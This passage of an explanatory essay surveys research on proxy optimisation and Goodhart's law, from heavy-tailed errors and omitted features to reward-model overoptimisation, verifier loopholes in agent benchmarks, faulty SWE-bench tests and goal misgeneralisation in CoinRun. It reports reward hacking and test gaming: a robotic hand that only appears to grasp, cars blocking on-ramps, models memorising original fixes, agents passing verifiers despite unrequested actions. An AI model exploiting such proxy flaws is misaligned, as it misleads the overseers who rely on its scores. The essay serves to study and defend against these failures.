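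If a proxy's error is independent of a bounded target, selecting heavily on the proxy at worst brings the target back to its average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the damage can be unlimited when the error is not independent. In their construction, the error has the same zero mean and the same variance for every value of the target, but its tail is heaviest for the worst candidates, so the highest proxy scores go to worse and worse candidates as selection increases. They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. The proxy and target had a correlation of 0.8 across the algorithms they considered. Among 100,000 versions, the highest target score was 56,539, while the version with the highest proxy score had a target score of 986.

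Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependent errors more systematically and give the possible outcomes of ever stricter selection these names:

- No Goodhart effect: the proxy stays correlated with the target among the top candidates, and the target approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation among the top candidates disappears, but the target still approaches its maximum.
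- Weak: the average target stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the average target falls to its minimum.

The earlier paper used "strong" for any negative correlation among the top candidates. The power-law case in the table is strong by that definition but only weak by the new one, because the average target value falls to 0.5, not 0.

Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the outcome is benign if target and error are jointly normal and the target varies more, whether or not the two are independent. The expected target is then the same multiple of the score at every level, so a tester can estimate that multiple from ordinary cases and rely on it for extreme ones. For example, if the target's variance is 1 and the error's is 0.25, the multiple is 0.8 when the two are independent and 0.76 when their covariance is 0.1.

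Their example of the strong outcome has a target that averages 1 and an error that is more likely to be huge when the target is near 0. In one version, a candidate with target g gets an error above x with probability exp(−g(1000x³ − 1)), for x ≥ 0.1. The proxy and target then have a correlation above 0.99. Ranked by the proxy, the top 1 in 1,000 candidates have an average target of about 7.9, but the top 1 in 27 million average about 0.0001. A tester who checked random cases would need tens of millions of them to notice this failure, whereas one who searched that many candidates for the highest proxy score would probably notice it by checking only the winner.

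More optimisation is safe if the proxy's errors have light tails and don't depend unfavourably on the target. Ordinary test results give little evidence about either condition, because the errors that matter are too rare to show up in them. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for research on how common heavy tails are in real applications.

### Features that the proxy leaves out

People sometimes know what a proxy is missing because they left it out on purpose. A video site can easily measure advertising revenue but not the well-being of its community. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a world described by a list of features. People want more of each feature, but limited resources force trade-offs between them, and each feature has a lowest possible value, its floor. The proxy increases with some of the features and ignores the rest.

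If optimisation settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy omits is provably at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were higher, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy score, so the state wouldn't have been final.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates this with two features, happiness x and beauty y. The target is x + y, neither feature can be negative, and resources limit them to

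2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best state has x = y ≈ 3.32 and a target value of 6.64. Now suppose that beauty is hard to measure, so someone uses x alone as the proxy and starts from a world where both features are 3. One path that the optimiser could take is this:

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

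At first the optimiser can use spare resources, so the target improves along with the proxy. Once those run out, each gain in happiness requires giving up more beauty than the one before. Giving up the last unit of beauty raises happiness by only 0.08, but the optimiser still does it because the proxy leaves out beauty.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a condition, which Neth calls Compactness, holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy can push the target below any level, given a low enough floor for an omitted feature. Compactness requires that, for any given value, the set of states that are worth at least that much to people and that the resource limit allows, ignoring the floors, is closed and bounded. This means that pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually either exceed the resource limit or make the world worth less than the given value. In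 the example, if beauty could fall to −10, the optimiser would end with a target value of about −5.7.

Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't ensure that the floor is low enough for the theorem to imply harm. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, the target rises from 4 to 4.25, so optimising the proxy leaves people better off even though Compactness holds. The condition is too strong because it excludes any target with a lower bound. If the target is never below zero, every state that resources allow is worth at least zero, and those states extend without limit when the floors are ignored. But putting x + y through an increasing function with values between 0 and 1 doesn't change which states are better than others, and optimising x still ends in the same corner.

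Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds when every state that is best by the target has at least one omitted feature above its floor. The proxy's final state is then never the best one. Actual Balance holds when some omitted feature starts above its floor and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the start. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance always holds, but Actual Balance holds only if beauty starts above zero and the target starts above 4.25, which is true of a start at 3 and 3 but not at 2 and 2.

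I think these conditions are a real improvement, although Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The condition is that any state with every omitted feature at its floor is worse than the present one, so little is left to prove once we know that every omitted feature ends there. It is still useful because people can sometimes judge whether it holds without measuring the target. For example, a university department may be confident that publishing any number of papers with no significance would be worse than its present output.

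The theorem also assumes that the omitted features compete with the measured ones for resources. When a model padded its short answers in the earlier toy example, the share of correct answers stayed at 52%, because the padding did not use up anything needed to answer correctly. With a strict limit on answer length, the padding could have crowded out the working.

An incomplete proxy is therefore safer if the omitted features can't fall far, or if something keeps the optimiser from changing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robot can raise the target by raising a suitable proxy if it holds the omitted features constant. If people also keep changing the proxy so that it always covers the features where a trade would currently help most and least, the process reaches the best possible state. Neth objects that people would then have to measure every feature at some point, when they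 need a proxy only because they can't. He more modestly suggests stopping when things seem to be getting worse, which requires knowing only whether the target is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell if the harm is delayed or has several causes.

### Following a proxy into a wall

The unhackability theorem shows that two different rewards nearly always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, but it doesn't show that training would move from the better policy to the worse one. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains when that is likely, again treating policies as points in a space of visit counts and rewards as directions in that space.

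The possible policies fill a region with flat walls. Training on a proxy roughly follows the steepest path up the proxy until it reaches a wall, then moves along the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy. On the earlier map, the proxy rises to the north and the target to the north-east, so each step north gains 1 unit of proxy and 0.71 of target. If the path then meets a wall where it can only continue west-north-west, each further step gains 0.38 of proxy and loses 0.38 of target.

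If the angle between the proxy's and the target's directions is less than 90° and training starts away from the walls, the first stretch of training always improves the target. Each new wall turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so further optimisation is more likely to make the target worse. A smaller angle between the two directions makes this less likely.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the target rises and then falls, using small simulated worlds such as grids and trees. Their proxies mixed the target with a second, random reward. The target fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of the experiments.

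They also derive a rule for stopping in time. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between proxy and target. Training should stop at the first step for which

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (the steepest possible rate of gain).

On the map, θ is 45°, so sin θ is 0.71. The path gains only 0.38 per step along the wall, which is less than sin θ, so training stops when the path reaches the wall. If the wall had run north-north-west, the path would have gained 0.92 per step and training would have continued. This would have been correct, because the target would still have been rising.

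If θ really is an upper limit, no target within that angle can fall before training stops. The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it stops training as soon as any target within the angle would start to fall, even if the actual target would rise. This lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. In four fifths of the experiments the target never fell, so stopping early could not help. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method for situations where avoiding a fall is essential.

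The rule also depends on θ, an angle to the target that can't be estimated without information about the target. If θ is set too low, the rule may give no protection. Someone who has no information and sets θ to 90° can hardly train, because sin θ is then 1 and the rule allows only a step straight in the proxy's direction.

### Staying near the cases where the proxy worked

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy works for ordinary behavior, which designers more often know. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward under a base policy, and call it r-correlated if that correlation is r. Such a proxy is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the base policy.

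Average speed correlates with short commutes in ordinary traffic, but it can be raised without shortening everyone's commute. Self-driving cars trained to maximise it blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary traffic includes almost no cases that would weaken the correlation.

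Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on what a new policy achieves:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Each gain is measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of its own reward. The last term contains the chi-squared divergence, used earlier to compare hospitals. Here it measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions have moved from the base policy's. The formula holds without assumptions about tails or independence, but only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does.

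In best-of-n sampling, this guarantee quickly weakens as n grows. For a single prompt, the chi-squared divergence is n²/(2n − 1) − 1 if the model rarely gives the same response twice. If the proxy's scores are normally distributed and r is 0.9, best-of-10 raises the proxy by 1.54 standard deviations, and the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.71. Best-of-1,000 raises the proxy by 3.24, but the term to subtract is 9.7, so the formula guarantees no gain. The correlation would have to be about 0.99 to guarantee any gain from best-of-1,000.

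The formula suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy's visits. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but theirs measures the KL divergence between the old and new policies' choices of action. Comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visits for a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, but the two can differ greatly in longer tasks. In a simulation of diabetes treatment where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses actions much like the base policy's, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

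The table shows the true reward from each kind of training in three simulations, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with the penalty on visits | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

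The penalty prevented the collapse in all three environments. It also allowed about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy for traffic and glucose, but only 11% for pandemic restrictions. These results somewhat overstate the penalty's benefit in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, and a developer without access to the target couldn't choose the strength that way.

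In their theory, the recommended strength is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy times √(1 − r²), so the developer needs to know only r and that standard deviation. An ordinary random sample can estimate r, unlike the tail of the error or the angle to the target, because r concerns only the cases that the base policy already produces.

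## Do test scores predict how a reward model or grader behaves in use?

Many developers choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. Higher-scoring reward models usually pick better answers in use, but some are almost useless for training, and some low-scoring ones work well. Researchers have traced several of these exceptions to causes that a developer can look for.

### Pairwise accuracy

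The most common test score is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the target. *RM-Bench* also uses this score, on which guessing gets about 50%. It ignores how large the difference is between the two responses in a pair. It also depends on the source of the responses, so a reward model may rank other models' responses well and do much worse on those of the model it is supposed to train.

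### Experiments with a known target

To compare test scores with results in use, researchers need the target's score for far more responses than people could judge. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), three OpenAI researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, kept 10% of the pairs for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

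The gold score first rose and then fell, both with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles both the highest gold score and the distance at which the model reaches it. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

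They also looked at whether test results could predict how well a proxy withstands optimisation. They hypothesised that two proxies with the same average loss on the held-out pairs would do equally well, even if one was larger and the other had more training data, but found only weak evidence for this. The clearest result was that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance on the held-out pairs and also gave poor gold scores after optimisation.

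A developer without a gold model can't fit these curves, because α and β come from the gold scores. The experiment also leaves out errors in the human judgements. The paper mentions a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons to study how the amount of training data matters. In their simplified theory, the expected gain in gold score is at most

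σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of gold scores, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, so the data can't help a developer find anything better than the best of those. If gold scores follow a normal distribution, the best of N responses improves only with the square root of log N.

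The same square-root form fitted their experiments with an R² of 97% to 99%. More data therefore raises the limit only slowly. Even if every response were relevant to every prompt, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would raise it by only 39%. Optimising past the point where K equals the logarithm can't raise the limit further, but it still moves the model away from the cases where the proxy is accurate.

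### RewardBench 2

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared test scores with results in use for many reward models. Most of their benchmark's 1,865 prompts come with one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to give the right one the highest score. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time. This is harder than ranking pairs, because a reward model that ranked each pair correctly 90% of the time, independently, would succeed on only 73% of these prompts. They cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. Other prompts have several equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow.

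The answers treated as correct sometimes come from a proxy too. For factual accuracy, Malik and colleagues relied on two language models and kept only the cases where the two agreed. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked language models whether summaries were supported by the articles they summarised. Two of the strongest models agreed on 89% of the summaries, but no model matched the human labels more than 74% of the time. Both models must therefore have disagreed with the human label on at least a fifth of the summaries.

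To see how well RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-n results, Malik and colleagues had a fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87, so the score accounts for about three quarters of the variation in that quality. When they tried stronger language models, so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. RewardBench 2 may therefore predict less about best-of-n results with a strong model.

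The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model against 17 of the reward models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows three of the reward models.

| | Reward model A | Reward model B | Reward model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu 3 8B SFT |
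| RewardBench 2 score | 72.9 | 67.9 | 49.8 |
| Result with best-of-16 | 56.4 | 53.8 | 48.0 |
| Result after PPO | 54.5 | 60.4 | 60.2 |

(The two kinds of result come from different sets of tasks, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.)

Reward model A had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and was the best at picking responses, yet training against it improved the language model by only 0.4 points. Training against reward model C, which scored 23 points lower on the benchmark, improved the language model by 6.1 points. Four other benchmarks, including *RM-Bench*, also scored A above C, so a developer who relied on them would still have chosen the worse of the two for training.

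Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to lineage, having found that PPO worked much better when the reward model and the policy came from the same line of models. Comparing A with B supports this, because they had the same preference data, number of passes over it and learning rate, and differed only in the model they were built from. Those starting models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT, were themselves fairly similar, since both descend from the same base model. The prompts also mattered, as two reward models built from Tulu 3 8B SFT but trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO reached only 57.0 and 58.5.

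Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72, but this comes almost entirely from one reward model that the researchers deliberately spoiled by reversing its training preferences. Without it, the correlation is 0.21. Among the nine unspoiled reward models that matched the policy in both lineage and prompts, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, while PPO results stayed between 59.5 and 60.7. A very low score was a useful warning, but above a moderate level, higher scores made no visible difference to PPO results.

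### Perfect accuracy and slow learning

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training against a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be extremely slow.

In the type of training they study, the model writes some responses, and those with above-average rewards become more likely, with larger changes for rewards further above the average. Suppose a model writes a good response half the time and a mediocre one half the time, and almost never writes gibberish. One reward model scores the good response 1, the mediocre one 0.99 and gibberish −1. It ranks every pair correctly, but the two responses the model usually writes get nearly the same reward, so training hardly changes anything. Another reward model scores them 1, −1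 and 0. It wrongly scores gibberish above the mediocre response, but its push towards the good response is 200 times as strong. Rescaling the rewards to a common range wouldn't help the accurate reward model, because the gap between gibberish and the other two responses already takes up most of its range.

Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's reward and the mean reward, taken over responses that the current policy writes. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

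(reward variance)^(−1/3),

if everything else about the training stays the same. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

They also show that, for any starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow, while one with almost no accuracy can make it fast. The inaccurate model can score a single excellent response far above the rest and rank all the others in reverse order. With 1,000 possible responses, its pairwise accuracy is at most 0.2%, but training still moves quickly towards the excellent response. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every response, and training that follows the exact gradient instead of estimating it from samples.

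Their experiments used ordinary language models. The target was again a large reward model, and the policy had 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's responses and responses from an existing dataset. They built a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the target's scores while keeping the scores in the same order.

| Proxy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on responses from the dataset |
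|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on the dataset's responses | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Target with shrunken gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training against the perfectly accurate proxy raised the target score significantly more slowly than training against less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training against one of the imperfect proxies raised the target score more than training against the target did. After one pass, improvement in the target score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. A measure that combined variance with accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

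These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of them built to have high accuracy and low variance, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with improvement. The results also concern the speed of improvement. When training against an imperfect proxy continued for long enough, the target score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, so accuracy still protects against the rise and fall that the OpenAI researchers found.

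Another of their experiments shows that high variance isn't enough. They trained several language models against four publicly available reward models, one of which had the highest variance for every language model. Training against that one produced the largest gains in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, these didn't become larger gains on the target. The best reward model also differed from one language model to another, which fits the importance of lineage in RewardBench 2. Low variance for that particular policy could be one reason why training with reward model A improved it so little, though Malik and colleagues didn't test this.

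### Testing on the same questions as in use

A benchmark should predict behaviour in use better if its cases resemble real ones. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of things the user cares about and two responses of similar general quality, only one of which covers those things. The best reward model tested scored 75.9% in its best subject area.

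They then used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and PPO training on the same questions, and had a language model grade the results against the same users' lists. Their benchmark predicted the ranking of the six models better than two earlier personalised benchmarks did. Its rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, while the earlier benchmarks reached at most 0.09 and 0.14.

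The overlap between test and use probably explains much of this advantage. Here the test and use share the same questions and grading criteria, while the earlier benchmarks contain other people's questions. The comparison is therefore useful for checking whether matching the cases helps, but it gives little indication of how well the benchmark would predict results for new users with different questions.

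Ma and colleagues seem to claim much too much when they call accuracy on their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. With six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The confidence intervals they report are for each reward model's accuracy, not for the correlation across the six models.

Most of the mismatch comes from one reward model, which was the least accurate of the six, at about 54%, but came second in both best-of-n and PPO. Leaving it out would raise the correlations to 0.70 and 0.90, though five models are an even smaller sample. PPO with two other reward models, whose accuracies were about 66% and 67%, made the language model worse, reducing its average grade from 0.136 to 0.077 and 0.093. PPO ran without any penalty for moving away from the original model, which may have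 made such failures more likely.

The correlation of 0.87 in RewardBench 2 came from 113 reward models of widely varying quality. Telling a terrible reward model from an excellent one is easier than ranking several with similar scores, so the correlation is less useful to a developer choosing among a few good candidates.

### Graders that run checks

Some graders, called verifiers, are ordinary programs that run a fixed check, such as comparing a database with the expected values. Developers use them to score benchmarks and to provide rewards in training. A verifier doesn't have to predict what a judge would prefer, but its checks may cover only part of the target.

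In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) examined the verifiers of two benchmarks for AI agents. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena uses the forms and catalogues of a workplace website. Abrich started with runs that completed a task correctly, made one change to each, and recorded whether the verifier still passed the changed run. A separate check of the stored data determined whether that run had done something wrong.

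| Change to a correct run | AppWorld: runs graded | AppWorld: confirmed wrong passes | WorkArena: runs graded | WorkArena: confirmed wrong passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out or alter requested work | 168 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| Add something nobody requested | 48 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

Both verifiers were good at checking that the agent had done what the user asked, but less reliable at checking that it had done nothing else. In one AppWorld task, an agent has to ask each coworker who hasn't paid for a work dinner to send their share. A run that asked one coworker twice still passed, because the tests matched each request to an expected payment but never counted the requests. With a count added, the tests rejected all six runs with duplicates and passed all six correct ones. AppWorld's tests also passed 33 other runs with a repeated action, but the repetition had added nothing to the stored data,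 so Abrich didn't count these as errors.

WorkArena's form verifier relies on a script in the web page that sets a flag when an agent changes a field outside the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, and the flag is usually lost before the verifier checks for it. Running the verifier after every entry caught 16 of 24 runs in which the agent changed an extra field. It missed the other 8, in which the agent filled in a text field or a field that links to another record just before submitting.

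Three published training methods use AppWorld's tests as rewards, on a set of 90 tasks that includes three versions of the dinner task. All three methods would give full reward to an otherwise correct run that sent a duplicate request. Because a run without the duplicate gets the same reward, training wouldn't teach an agent to send duplicates, but it also wouldn't correct an agent that already sent them. In AppWorld's published runs from 2024, agents sent duplicates in 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request, although all 29 failed the tests.

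Abrich wrote the changes by hand after reading the verifiers' code, so the counts don't show how common such loopholes are. Of 84 planned WorkArena comparisons, 48 couldn't be completed. Abrich also didn't train an agent to see whether it would exploit the loopholes. Abrich founded a company that makes tools for checking automated actions, and discloses this interest.

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) studied optimisation against deliberately faulty verifiers for arithmetic answers, commands to software tools, and short programs. The arithmetic verifier, for example, accepted a response if the right number appeared first, even if the final answer was wrong. The three verifiers accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong answers that Ray generated. A simple search for highly rewarded answers then reached an average reward of 0.97 on arithmetic, but a stricter verifier accepted only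 15% of those answers. In each of 100 trials with the arithmetic and tool-command verifiers, it took at most four tries to get a reward for a wrong answer.

Those rates are high because Ray built the faults in. When Ray tested existing software, math-verify, a program for checking mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray had labelled wrong. All ten had the right value in the wrong format, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the rules of the task. A verifier based on SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third program, jsonschema, rejected all 80 faulty commands because it couldn't read any of them, so the result doesn't show whether it can recognise a faulty command. A low rate of wrong passes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many answers the verifier could read.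 Ray's tasks were very simple, and Ray points out that the strict verifiers are also only proxies for correctness.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

Verifiers can also reject correct work. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that a fix must pass two sets of tests: one that fails on the original code and should pass once the problem is solved, and one that checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else. OpenAI created this version partly because many tests in the original benchmark were too specific and might reject good solutions.

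In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that the same fault remained. The company audited 27.6% of the problems, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. The Decoder, a technology news site, mistakenly reported the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark. The audit found the fault in at least 16% of all the problems. The best models were then failing about 19%, so faulty tests may have caused a large part of these failures.

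According to The Decoder, OpenAI also found that Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had memorised some of the original fixes. This probably makes the faulty tests more misleading. If a test requires details of the original fix, a model that has memorised it will pass, while a model that works out a different correct solution may fail. A higher score could then reflect more memorisation instead of better programming. Using such a test as a reward would train a model to reproduce particular solutions.

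FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, grades a change by whether the project's maintainer would accept it into the code. This target is closer to what programmers want from a coding model. A maintainer can accept a correct fix that looks nothing like the original, and can reject one that passes every test but changes something nobody asked for. But maintainers can disagree, and few have time to review thousands of changes during training. A developer who wants to use their judgement as a reward therefore has to predict it, and the prediction is another proxy.

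## Can changing one feature at a time show which property a proxy tracks?

A proxy's test score doesn't show which property produced it. In the toy example, the 100 answers were equally consistent with a grader that scored length and one that scored correctness. To tell these graders apart, a tester can make a short correct answer by cutting a long solution down to its last few lines. This is a counterfactual test, in which the tester changes one property of a case, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the score changes as the target would.

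If the grader's verdict depends only on whether an answer is long and whether it is correct, four rules fit the original 100 answers. Two edits tell them apart:

| The proxy passes an answer if it is | Wrong guess, padded past 200 words | Correct solution, cut to under 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fail | Pass |
| Long | Pass | Fail |
| Long and correct | Fail | Fail |
| Long or correct | Pass | Pass |

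For this small class of rules, agreement on both edited answers certifies that the proxy tracks correctness. Agreement on only one would not be enough, because the padded wrong guess does not rule out "long and correct" and the shortened correct solution does not rule out "long or correct".

A tester can also check whether only these two features matter. Changing the final number in a correct solution produces a long incorrect answer, and so does padding a wrong guess. If the grader passes one and fails the other, it must be responding to something besides length and correctness.

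### Sensitivity and safety

Philosophers disagree about a similar question concerning knowledge. Robert Nozick proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that you know something only if you wouldn't believe it if it were false, a condition called sensitivity. Ernest Sosa and others prefer a condition called safety, that you couldn't easily have held the belief and been wrong. Sosa's example is a person who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of a tall building and believes it will soon be in the basement. If the bag snagged, the person would still believe this, so the belief isn't sensitive. But bags hardly ever snag, so the belief is safe, and Sosa thinks the person knows where the bag will be.

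Suppose a proxy passes a correct answer. Its verdict is sensitive if the proxy would fail the answer in the closest case where the answer is wrong, even if that case is remote. Its verdict is safe if the answer is correct in every nearby case where the proxy passes it, regardless of what happens in remote cases.

A verdict can be safe without being sensitive. When a reliable program lists the first 300 prime numbers, the length proxy passes the list, but it would also pass the list if one number were wrong, so its verdict is not sensitive. The verdict is still safe, because the program hardly ever makes mistakes and the proxy could not easily have passed a wrong list. It would no longer be safe if a careless student wrote the list instead.

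A grader can also catch the smallest edit that spoils an answer and still miss larger ones. Suppose a correct answer needs both valid working and the right final number, but the grader checks only the number. If the smallest edit that spoils an answer is to change one digit of that number, the grader will catch it but miss a slightly larger edit that breaks a step in the working. A tester should therefore spoil answers in several ways rather than rely on the smallest edit.

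Which cases count as close depends on what the tester imagines changing. If the earlier program that prints either a full proof or "no solution" had failed to find a proof, the length proxy would have rejected its short answer. If someone had instead altered one line of the printed proof, the proxy would have passed it. The first change matters while the program writes the answers, but the second matters as soon as anyone can write or edit answers to get a high score.

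The tester's belief about a proxy can be safe or sensitive too. If her tests never include the conditions that trigger a hidden fault, she would believe the proxy was sound even if it had one, so her belief is insensitive. It may still be safe if such faults are very unlikely given how developers built the proxy. A random sample from ordinary use mainly supports a claim about safety, because it measures how often errors occur in nearby cases. Counterfactual tests can reach cases that ordinary use rarely or never produces.

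### Invariance to features that shouldn't matter

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal definition for half of what these tests look for. Let Z be a feature that shouldn't affect a prediction, and let X(z) be the input that we would have seen if Z had taken the value z, with everything else unchanged. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that changing Z alone never changes the output of a predictor f:

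f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from exceptions with probability zero. Changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", for example, shouldn't change a program's estimate of whether a restaurant review is favorable.

A good proxy for correctness has to change its verdict when correctness changes, as well as being invariant to features like length. A grader that fails every answer is invariant to length, but also to everything else, including correctness.

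Ordinary data can't establish invariance, because nobody observes the same text both with and without the feature. Veitch and colleagues derive statistical patterns that an invariant predictor must show, and the pattern depends on what causes what. If a film's star rating shapes the text of a review and genre shouldn't matter, predictions must be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating. In another case, the text of a product review determines how many readers find it helpful, and sentiment shouldn't matter. If a common cause, such as the type of product, also links sentiment and helpfulness, predictions must be independent of sentiment over all reviews. A predictor that lacks the required pattern isn't invariant, but having the pattern doesn't prove invariance. In the toy example, a tester couldn't check for the first pattern, because that requires comparing long and short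 answers that are equally correct, and the 100 answers include no such pairs.

Invariance is useful when circumstances change. Under some further conditions, the invariant predictor that is most accurate on the training data is also the most accurate invariant predictor in a new setting that differs only in how Z and the target are associated. For example, if happy customers wrote the helpful reviews in one shop and unhappy customers wrote them in another, a predictor of helpfulness that ignored sentiment could work in both.

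### Moving the coin

The CoinRun experiment mentioned earlier includes a very clean counterfactual test. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play this platform game on 100,000 generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

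The share of coins collected is a misleading measure of this failure, since an agent that runs to the right will bump into many coins on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava better, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right after passing it. Langosco and colleagues dealt with the same problem by calculating how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it.

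They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and a larger share reduced it further. In the other 98%, running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward, so training favored one over the other only in the 2%.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with a different kind of variety. Its agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, and then found coins anywhere in a level. So little variety isn't always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, they had to spread the cheese over a fairly large region before the agent stopped relying on location.

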